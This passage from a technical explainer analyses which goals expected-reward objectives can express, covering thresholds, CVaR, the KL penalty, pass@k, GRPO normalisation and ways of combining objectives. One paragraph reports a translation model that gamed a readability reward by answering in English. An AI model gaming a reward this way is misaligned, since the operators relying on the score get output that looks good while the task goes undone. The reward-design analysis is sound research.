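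Comparing each response with real data doesn't train a model to reproduce the proportions in that data. Suppose a developer wants a model to imitate survey respondents, 70% of whom say "yes" to a question. After each run, the developer draws a respondent at random and gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches. A model that says "yes" on 70% of runs matches with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always says "yes" matches with probability 0.7, so training favours it.

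The developer could instead ask the model to state the percentage of people who would say "yes". A scorer can then check the percentage, because it is part of the response.

### Thresholds and the worst 5%

Suppose Alice wants a model to answer a certain prompt in verse on at least half of its runs and has no preference beyond that. Subramani and colleagues prove that no score for complete runs can express a goal of this kind. Let v be the score for verse and p the score for prose. Always writing verse must tie with writing it half the time:

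v = ½ × v + ½ × p

This requires v = p. But then always writing prose ties with always writing verse, and Alice wanted prose to be worse.

This failure is harmless if she only needs a policy that meets the threshold, because she can score verse above prose and the optimal policy will write verse every time. The failure matters when verse has a drawback, such as being less clear. Each additional poem then brings the same net gain or loss as the one before, so training pushes towards all verse or all prose, and nothing makes it settle at half.

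Subramani and colleagues show that a different kind of objective can express the threshold. It scores verse 1 and prose 0, averages the scores, and then returns 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Applying a function to the average in this way can produce an objective that no whole-response reward matches, while applying one to each score before averaging just produces another whole-response reward.

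Tail-risk measures are similar. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a policy's worst outcomes, such as its lowest-scoring 5% of responses. Suppose a safe response scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0:

| Share of harmful responses | Expected score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 |

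No other choice of scores can reproduce the ranking in the last column. The policy with 5% harmful responses is an even mix of the policies with 0% and 10%, so its expected score must be halfway between theirs. But CVaR ties it with the 10% policy. Expected scores could match that tie only if safe and harmful responses scored the same, and then all the policies would tie.

An average can still reflect some caution, for example if the model is trained on the square root of each response's score. But each harmful response lowers the average by the same amount however many others there are, so reducing their share from 10% to 9% raises the average exactly as much as reducing it from 2% to 1%. The first reduction leaves CVaR unchanged, while the second raises it by 0.2.

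### The same answer to two paraphrases

Suppose users ask "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and "Does a hot dog count as a sandwich?" equally often, in separate conversations. Alice doesn't mind whether the model says yes or no, as long as it gives both users the same answer. Let r₁ be the reward for an answer to the first question and r₂ the reward for an answer to the second. Four policies always give the same answer to each question:

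J(yes, yes) = ½ × r₁(yes) + ½ × r₂(yes)

J(no, no) = ½ × r₁(no) + ½ × r₂(no)

J(yes, no) = ½ × r₁(yes) + ½ × r₂(no)

J(no, yes) = ½ × r₁(no) + ½ × r₂(yes)

The two consistent policies add up to the same four terms as the two inconsistent ones:

J(yes, yes) + J(no, no) = J(yes, no) + J(no, yes)

The two consistent policies therefore can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues' XOR task relies on the same argument, with two states instead of two prompts. If one prompt is more common than the other, the weights in the average change, but the two consistent policies' scores still add up to the same total as the two inconsistent ones'.

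Memory solved the two-step version of XOR because a single run contained both choices. Here each response contains only one of the answers, so even a score based on every token can't depend on whether the answers match. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0 on both questions, the policy that always answers "yes" averages 1 and the inconsistent policies average ½. The policy that always answers "no" averages 0, even though it is just as consistent as the one that always answers "yes".

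This limit isn't a problem when each question has one correct answer, because rewarding correct answers also makes them consistent. It matters when several answers are acceptable but the model shouldn't switch between them. For example, a bank might accept either decision on a borderline loan application but want the same decision for two applicants whose files differ only in their names.

Another case is a secret in two halves, with a separate prompt asking for each. Suppose Alice considers either half useful and harmless alone but the two together dangerous. She wants the model to reveal exactly one half and doesn't mind which. The scores for revealing only the first half and only the second again add up to the same total as the scores for revealing both and revealing neither, so the first two policies can't both beat the other two. If Alice only needs revealing both to come last, she can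 score refusals higher, but the best policy then refuses both requests. Abel and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which three of four policies are acceptable. A Markov reward can rank all three above the fourth, but it can't make all three optimal without making the fourth optimal too.

For policies that answer at random, the chance of agreement shows why averaging fails. If a policy says "yes" to the first question with probability p and to the second with probability q, its answers agree with probability:

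p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

This expression multiplies the probabilities for the two prompts together, whereas an expected score only adds them up with fixed weights.

Subramani and colleagues ask whether goals that no average can express might be unreasonable, since they must break one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Alice's wish for consistency is reasonable, and her preferences break the independence axiom only when each outcome is a single answer. If an outcome is a pair of answers, she can score matching pairs 1 and mismatched pairs 0, and her preferences between lotteries over pairs satisfy all four axioms. A trainer could therefore express her goal by sampling an answer to each question and scoring the two together.

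### What other kinds of objective can express

Subramani and colleagues checked all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 kinds of objective to see whether the first kind can express every policy ordering that the second can. Whole-response scores, which they describe as "functions from trajectories to reals", can express everything that ordinary Markov rewards, reward machines and formulas of linear temporal logic can. A linear temporal logic formula is true or false of a complete run, for example "every opened file is eventually closed".

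They assume throughout that policies are stationary, meaning that the choice of action depends only on the current state. They do so because common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, produce such policies. On the token tree this assumption excludes no policies, because the current state is the entire text so far. In other settings, an agent may choose actions based on history that the state leaves out. The impossibility results still hold for such agents, because adding policies to a ranking never makes it easier to match, but some of the positive results fail.

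An objective that applies a function to the average, as in the verse example, can also favor consistency. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores −1 on both questions, the absolute value of the average is 1 for the two consistent policies and 0 for the two inconsistent ones. Subramani and colleagues use the same method for the XOR task.

A function of a single average gives the same value to any two policies with the same average score. Suppose Alice wants a model to settle on one of three greetings and doesn't mind which. If all three scores differ, some mix of the highest- and lowest-scoring greetings has the same average as the middle one, so the function gives that mix the same value as always using the middle greeting. If two greetings have equal scores, it gives alternating between them the same value as always using one.

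Several averages contain more information than one. A reward of 1 for one particular response and 0 for all others has an average equal to the probability of that response. With one such reward for every response, a function of the averages can depend on anything about the policy's distribution. Subramani and colleagues prove a general version with a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, but acknowledge that so many rewards may be unworkable in practice. A particular goal may need very few. The hot dog example needs only the probability of "yes" for each question.

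Suppose Alice ranks policies by average safety and uses average helpfulness only to break exact ties. Subramani and colleagues prove that if both averages can vary continuously and independently, no function that assigns each policy a single real number can reproduce this ranking.

To see why, take all the policies with an average safety of 0.7. They differ in helpfulness, so their numbers must spread over an interval with some width. The policies at 0.71 need an interval entirely above that one, because any of them beats any policy at 0.7. So every level of safety needs its own interval, and no two intervals can overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so we could label every level of safety with a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to label every level.

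## Training objectives that depend on more than the average score

The limits on averages apply when training maximises only the expected score. Developers often also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, score several responses together, or rescale the scores within a group. The expected score is linear in the response probabilities, but these changes can make the objective nonlinear. A nonlinear objective can rank policies in ways that averaging a reward for single responses cannot.

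### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference (starting) model, π_ref. For one prompt x and a penalty of strength β, the objective becomes:

J_β(π) = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y) − β × Σ π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. If the reference model outputs "heads" half the time, a policy that always outputs "heads" has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

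*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y | x) is:

R(x, y) − β × (log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + 1)

At the optimum, this must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower derivative to one with a higher derivative would raise the objective. So log(π/π_ref) must equal R/β plus a constant, which gives:

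π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that this optimum is unique by rewriting the objective as β × (log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)). The KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so every other policy does worse.

The penalty therefore lets a developer choose scores that make an even split between two responses optimal. Suppose the reference model says "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" otherwise. With equal scores, the optimum is the same 90–10 split. With β = 0.1, scoring "tails" 0.22 higher (β × log 9) makes an even split the only optimum. The same method works for any target distribution q that gives every response some probability. The developer sets R(x, y) to β × log(q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and q becomes the optimum. But these scores depend on the reference model's probabilities,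 so the same scores would have a different optimum if the developer started from another model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. The first depends only on log π_ref(y | x), which is fixed for each response, so it acts like an ordinary addition to the reward. The second is the policy's entropy, a nonlinear measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, and it is the only source of the penalty's curvature.

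The penalty doesn't help with the two hot dog questions, because the objective still adds up a separate term for each prompt. Subramani and colleagues likewise find that regularised objectives, which include such penalties, can express some tasks that reward machines and linear temporal logic can't, but can't express others that those methods can.

### Why the penalty leaves a trace of every response

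The formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability, however low its score. This happens because the logarithm in the derivative falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so restoring a tiny amount of probability always increases the objective.

Suppose the reference model gives a banned response with probability 1%. The banned response scores 0 and everything else scores 1. At β = 0.1, its probability at the optimum is:

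0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × e^10) ≈ 0.00000046

| β | Probability of the banned response at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 in 10 million |
| 0.05 | 2.1 in 100 billion |

Over a billion such prompts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give the banned response about 460 times, whereas without the penalty it would never do so.

The penalty can also keep correct answers rare. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it only about 2% of the time. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same trade-off, in which the penalty preserves variety when the starting model is reasonably capable but can hinder learning when that model is weak.

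Dymetman shows how much the right β depends on the reference model. To reach a 90% success rate, β must be about 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Using one β across a training set therefore sets different target success rates for different problems.

### When a small penalty fails to preserve variety

When answers score either 0 or 1, a very small penalty should break the tie between correct answers in favour of variety. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion.

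But the model may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one. It can still produce a correct sequence nearly every time by repeating a single token.

At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that use more than one token. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal but made more mistakes, which the objective penalizes more than lost variety when β is small.

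A real language model can condition later tokens on the first, so it would pass this test. Dymetman argues that the same pressure applies whenever the model cannot reach the ideal distribution, but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The example also shows that the guarantee of positive probability has limited practical value, since a policy that writes 000 on 99.6% of runs satisfies it.

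### Pass@k

Tests of mathematics and coding often allow several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose two problems are equally common. A generalist policy solves each half the time, while a specialist always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The generalist's pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 on each problem, while the specialist's averages (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

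No reward for single responses can rank policies by pass@2. To see why, add a second specialist that always solves the second problem and never the first, and suppose each problem has just one right and one wrong response. The generalist's response probabilities are then exactly halfway between those of the two specialists. Because the expected score is linear, any reward R gives:

J(generalist) = ½ × J(first specialist) + ½ × J(second specialist)

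The generalist can't score higher than both specialists, but on pass@2 it beats each of them by 0.25.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) trains models on pass@k directly. The method samples n responses and gives each correct one a reward of k/n. A wrong response gets k/n multiplied by the chance that a random choice of k − 1 other responses from the group includes a correct one. For pass@2 with four responses, one of them correct, the correct response gets 0.5 and the wrong ones get 0.17. If three are correct, every possible pair contains a correct response, so all four get 0.5 and training doesn't favor any of them.

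The table shows percentage success rates on held-out problems, averaged over three training runs. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of reasoning puzzles, and the researchers used an easy subset of it.

| Model and test | Pass@1, trained for pass@1 | Pass@1, trained for pass@8 | Pass@16, trained for pass@1 | Pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
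| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

On mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 lowered the score for a single attempt by a few points and raised the score over sixteen attempts by more. On the puzzles it raised both scores, probably because ordinary training stalled before the model had found many solutions to learn from. In another experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. The final model did better over several attempts without doing worse on a single attempt.

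### Rewarding the best or the worst of a group

Pass@k extends to scores other than 0 and 1 by taking the expected best score among k responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a way to stabilize training on this objective. Walder and Karkhanis show that the objective rewards risk. In their example, the policy outputs a number, and the score rises as the number approaches 1 but drops to zero above it. The best policy centers its attempts closer to 1 as k grows, because more of them can overshoot as long as one lands just below.

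The two policies for drafting discharge notes have the same expected score, 0.6. The steady policy scores 0.6 every time, while the erratic one scores 1 on 60% of runs and 0 on the rest. If training rewards the better of two responses, the expected reward is still 0.6 for the steady policy but 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for the erratic one. A hospital that will use whichever note it gets would do better to train on the worse of two responses, which gives 0.6 for the steady policy and 0.6² = 0.36 for the erratic one.

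Training on the worst score in a larger group of responses can put more emphasis on eliminating rare failures. If a safe response scores 1 and a harmful one 0, the expected worst score among 20 responses is the probability that all 20 are safe. Cutting the rate of harmful responses from 10% to 9% raises this probability from 0.12 to 0.15, while cutting the rate from 2% to 1% raises it from 0.67 to 0.82. The second cut raises the expected worst score five times as much as the first, although both raise the average score by the same amount.

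### What group-normalised training optimises

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as widely adopted for training reasoning models and agents.

Subtracting the mean score doesn't change the objective. Gong and colleagues show that after subtracting the average score of the other responses from each response's score, the update still points, on average, in the direction that raises the expected score. Including the response's own score in the average only shrinks the update by a constant factor, and Han and Hu note that a developer can absorb this factor into the learning rate.

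Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its 0-or-1 scores is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with large groups GRPO maximises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) over problems, because the derivative of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reach the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Both analyses leave out the KL penalty and GRPO's limits on the size of each update.

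The same reasoning applies to other methods. In the table, the weight is the derivative of the function, which measures how much the function changes when p rises slightly.

| Method | Function of p | Weight at p = 1% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 × arcsin(√p) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling (training only on the correct responses) | close to log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
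| Pass@2 | 1 − (1 − p)² | 1.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

GRPO's objective is therefore higher for an even spread of success when problems are hard and for an uneven one when they are easy. With two problems, the objective is 1.05 for success rates of 25% and 25%, compared with 0.79 for 50% and 0%. But it is 2.09 for success rates of 75% and 75%, compared with 2.36 for 100% and 50%. In both cases, pass@2 is higher for the even spread, and the expected score is the same for either spread.

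The group size determines how far GRPO departs from the expected score. With two responses, a group produces an update only if one is right and the other wrong. The standard deviation is then always ½, so dividing by it doubles every update and leaves the objective unchanged. With four responses, Davis and Recht's exact formula implies that a problem the model almost never solves gets about 1.07 times the weight of one it solves half the time. With sixteen, the formula gives it twice the weight.

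Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. If a model could solve every problem every time, doing so would be best under all of them. The choice matters when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, and they expect the best function to vary by task.

The division does clear harm in one setting, when models are trained to predict the probability of events with random outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that standard GRPO made these models extremely overconfident, while GRPO without the division and two other common algorithms left them well calibrated. This affects the earlier workaround of asking a model to state the percentage of people who would answer "yes", because that percentage is useful only if training doesn't push it towards 0 or 100.

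### Dividing a score by how common the answer is

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that training on the expected score tends to eliminate all but one of several equally good answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30%, and a wrong one 20%. Both correct answers beat the average score by 0.2, but the update to each is proportional to its probability, so the more common one gains faster and its lead grows. The process stops only if no worse answer remains to lower the average.

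The proposed remedy is to divide each response's score by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If nine of ten coin flips come up heads and both answers score 1, each "heads" gets 1.11 and the single "tails" gets 10. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its score, so if heads and tails score equally, the model ends up giving each half the time, whatever its starting probabilities. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. The distance from the target distribution was 0.028 for ordinary GRPO and 0.003 for the modified version. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

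Making probability proportional to score can be a poor goal when there are many bad answers. If one answer scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.1, the best answer gets only about 1% of the probability. The method also needs a rule for deciding whether two responses give the same answer. If every essay in a group counts as different, they all have the same frequency, so dividing by frequency multiplies all their scores by the same number.

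*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also trains on groups of responses, with the aim of making them good, varied and free of repetition.

### What a score for a group can express

Suppose a developer samples k independent responses to a prompt and gives the whole group one number, S. The expected value is:

Σ π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x) × … × π(y_k | x) × S(x, y₁, …, y_k)

Each term multiplies k response probabilities, so the objective is a polynomial of degree k in those probabilities. When k = 1, it is the ordinary expected score.

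Every polynomial of degree k or less is also the expected value of some group score. For example, π(a)² × π(b) is the probability that the first three responses are a, a and b in that order, so it is the expected value of a score that is 1 for that sequence and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of such scores can give any polynomial of degree k or less, with the scores for lower-degree terms depending on only some of the responses. Davis and Recht similarly prove that with 0-or-1 scores, a developer can make training follow any polynomial in p of degree up to k by choosing how to weight the responses in a group of k.

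A developer can train a model to simulate a fair coin by scoring two responses together. The pair scores 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. A model that says "heads" with probability p then has an expected score of 2p(1 − p), which has a single peak at p = ½. Unlike the KL penalty, this method doesn't require knowing the starting model. The developer can also score responses to different prompts together, for example by rewarding a pair of answers to the hot dog questions for agreeing.

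The degree also determines how many responses are needed to estimate an objective without bias. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, and the average of anything computed from fewer than k responses is a polynomial of lower degree. So, as Walder and Karkhanis state, no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k responses.

Alice wants verse on at least half of all runs and has no preference beyond that. No score for a finite group of responses can express this exactly, though scores for large groups can come close. Her objective must be flat from 50% to 100% and lower below 50%, but the expected score of a finite group is a polynomial in the rate of verse, and a polynomial that is flat over an interval is flat everywhere. If a group of 100 responses scores 1 when at least half are in verse and 0 otherwise, a policy that writes verse 60% of the time averages about 0.98, and one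 that writes it 40% of the time averages about 0.03.

Each group still gets a single real number, and averaging those numbers gives each policy one as well. Alice ranks policies by safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. No function that gives each policy one real number can reproduce that ranking, whatever the group size.

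## Combining several objectives into one number

Developers usually want several things from a response, such as helpfulness and safety, and often score each one separately. To train on these scores, they have to combine them, and it matters whether they do this before or after averaging.

Suppose each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score from 0 to 10, and Alice judges by the lower of the two. One policy always gives a response that scores 4 on both, written (4, 4). Another gives a helpful but dangerous (10, 0) response half the time and a useless but safe (0, 10) refusal the other half.

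| Method | Always (4, 4) | Even mix of (10, 0) and (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worse score in each response, then average | 4 | 0 |
| Average each score, then take the worse average | 4 | 5 |

The first method is inner combination and the second is outer combination. For any combining rule f, they are:

Inner: E[f(R₁(x, y), R₂(x, y))]

Outer: f(E[R₁(x, y)], E[R₂(x, y)])

When f is the minimum, the steady policy scores 4 under both inner and outer combination. The mix scores 0 under inner combination and 5 under outer combination, so it ranks below the steady policy in the first case and above it in the second.

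Inner combination is usually closer to what a user needs, because each user gets a particular response, not an average. Outer combination suits objectives that concern different people. For example, a developer may want to raise the average quality in English or in Swahili, whichever is lower. A response in one language doesn't help speakers of the other, so the developer can only compare averages.

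### Which combinations a single score can express

A whole-response reward can express any inner rule, because the developer can compute f for each response and use the result as R(x, y). The rule can be a minimum, a product or a gate, such as one that counts helpfulness only if safety is at least 7. Subramani and colleagues include inner rules in their equivalence result for scores on complete runs.

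A reward cannot always reproduce an outer rule. Consider one policy that always gives the (10, 0) response, another that always gives the (0, 10) response, and an even mix of the two. Under any reward, the mix's expected reward is halfway between those of the other two policies. But the outer minimum, which takes the smaller of a policy's two average scores, gives each of those policies 0 and gives the mix 5, so no reward can match it.

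Weighted sums escape this problem because they give the same result before and after averaging:

E[w₁R₁ + w₂R₂] = w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂]

Theorem 1 in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows there are no other exceptions. Suppose a rule ranks policies using only their averages on k objectives. If a single reward can produce the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the k rewards can too.

According to a corollary in the paper, no single reward can express the outer minimum, which the paper calls MaxMin, unless one objective's average is never higher than any other's, whatever the policy. In that case, only that objective matters. The corollary misses a second exception, where the objectives all rank policies the same way. For example, if the second score is always double the first, and both can be positive or negative, neither is always lower, but the minimum still ranks policies exactly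 as the first score does.

### Why seeing the whole response doesn't help

Skalse and Abate state their theorem for Markov rewards, but the proof also works for whole-response rewards. Start with a policy that gives every response some probability. Take two percentage points from a (5, 5) response, and give one to a (10, 0) response and one to a (0, 10) response. Neither average changes, so any outer rule ties the old policy with the new one. A reward that matches the rule must therefore satisfy:

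R(10, 0) + R(0, 10) = 2 × R(5, 5)

The same reasoning applies to every shift in probability that leaves both averages unchanged. The expected score and both averages are linear in the response probabilities. If one linear function stays constant whenever several others do, it is a weighted sum of those others plus a constant. The expected score must therefore be a weighted sum of the two averages, plus a constant.

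This argument does not restrict what R can depend on. Skalse and Abate also give an intuition that does involve memory. If each step earns a point on one objective or the other, an agent trying to keep the two totals level has to know what it has earned so far. A Markov reward, however, always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. The token tree's states record the past, which removes that obstacle, but the proof still holds.

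### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had proved a similar theorem about people instead of objectives. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used it to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a finite population and a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

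- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

The overall ranking must then follow the average of a sum of the individual utilities, with a suitable scale for each person.

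Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as a generalisation of Harsanyi's. In their setting, there may be infinitely many possible runs, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. For a single prompt with a cap on response length, there are finitely many possible responses and an unrestricted policy can give them any probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem applies directly, with objectives in place of people.

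Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting a fruit they like. In one lottery either both get it or neither does, and in the other exactly one of them does. Each person's chances are the same in both lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good. For helpfulness and safety, the equivalent requirement is:

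R(10, 10) + R(0, 0) = R(10, 0) + R(0, 10)

An inner minimum breaks this rule, because the left side is 10 and the right side is 0. Alice has a good reason to break it, because she wants responses that are both helpful and safe, and the two averages don't show how often a response is both.

Some philosophers reject the Pareto condition for people on similar grounds. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject it, and only one of the lotteries guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal. By contrast, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about AI, argues that the theorem's axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that an AI's utility function needs a separate term for equality.

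Another dispute concerns what the sum measures. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Developers face a similar problem because the theorem doesn't determine which scales to use for helpfulness and safety scores.

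### Do weighted sums miss parts of the trade-off curve?

A policy is efficient if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The average scores of the efficient policies form a trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. A common complaint is that weighted sums can't reach some points on this curve. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) say these points lie where the curve bends inwards.

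Suppose the only possible responses are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them beats another on both scores, so all three are efficient if the policy must always give the same response. But no weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first. If the two weights add up to 1, at least one of the other responses scores 5 or more, while (4, 4) scores 4.

The complaint does not hold once policies can mix responses freely. An even mix of the two extreme responses averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient. In general, mixing two policies can achieve any weighted average of their average scores. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set, which has no inward bends, and every efficient point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights.

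An efficient point may tie with others for the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, the even mix and a policy that always gives the dangerous response both score 5. If the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.51, always giving the dangerous response becomes the only optimum. If the third response were (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would be the only optimum for any helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6. With many prompts, the optimum tends to change more gradually, because different prompts switch at different weights.

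This also makes Theorem 1 less of a problem in practice. The best policy under an outer minimum is efficient if no other policy's lower average is as high. It then maximises some weighted sum, even though no weighted sum ranks all the other policies correctly. The weights are hard to find because they depend on what the model can achieve. Skalse and Abate suggest following the slope of the outer rule directly, if it is smooth. In effect, the trainer then uses a weighted sum and keeps updating the weights. For example, if the rule is the product of the two averages, each objective's weight is the other's current average. At averages of 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, safety gets four times the weight.

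The complaint can apply again if a model can't represent every mixture. If a small model could learn any of the three responses but couldn't alternate between them, (4, 4) would be efficient again, and no weighted sum would select it. A developer could avoid this by deploying two models and choosing between them at random. But someone who wants (4, 4) because it is never dangerous doesn't want the mixture, and can train on the inner minimum instead.

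### "Reward is enough" and the reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company.

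The reward in "Reward is enough" is a single number. In a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, the paper states that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It treats learning with several objectives as a specialised problem, and argues that a solution to the general problem would also solve the special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They argue that weighted sums exclude some trade-offs, and that strict priorities have no scalar representation. They also point to animals, which pursue food, water and social contact without giving them fixed weights, so that food, for example, matters more to an animal when it is hungry.

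They find the pebble example alarming because it resembles a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They think engineers can't be expected to choose the right trade-off on the first attempt. An agent with separate rewards can learn policies for several trade-offs and switch quickly when priorities change. After a bad decision, it can also report which trade-off was responsible.

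The two papers are partly about different questions. Silver and colleagues are mainly concerned with which abilities would emerge, and a reward could produce many abilities without being able to express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They are also right that most outer rules for expressing goals can't be matched by any scalar reward. But a list of scores doesn't rank policies until someone chooses a rule for combining them, and if that rule works within each response, the result is again a scalar reward. A whole-response reward can also weight the objectives differently for different prompts.

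The practical argument for keeping separate scores holds even if a scalar reward can express the goal. Scores of 10 and 0 add up to the same total as scores of 5 and 5. A developer who keeps only the total can't change the weights later or find out which objective the model did poorly on.

### How developers combine rewards in practice

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) reports that recent work on training with several rewards mostly adds them up and applies GRPO to the total. Some developers use a rubric, a checklist whose items a grader marks separately. Adding up the marks is also an inner combination.

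Equal weights don't guarantee that rewards influence training equally. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little influence on training.

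Researchers saw one objective improve while another got worse when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and its answer scored 0.99 for readability.

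The remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the total. The Llama model then reached 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A judge model preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after ordinary GRPO. Two other models also did better with separate normalisation.

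Liu and colleagues propose the same change for a different reason. Suppose a group has two responses and each can earn up to two points. Ordinary GRPO produces the same update whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Separate normalisation makes the second update twice as large. They also rescale the results across the whole batch, which affects only the overall size of the update.

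*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, points out that separate normalisation also distinguishes between responses with equal totals. Suppose one of four responses is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. The first three each earn one point, so ordinary GRPO gives them equal credit. With separate normalisation, the correct response gets 0.63 and the short ones get 0.37 each, because correctness is rarer in the group.

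This changes the objective. With large groups and 0-or-1 rewards, separate normalisation maximises the sum of GRPO's arcsine function over the objectives:

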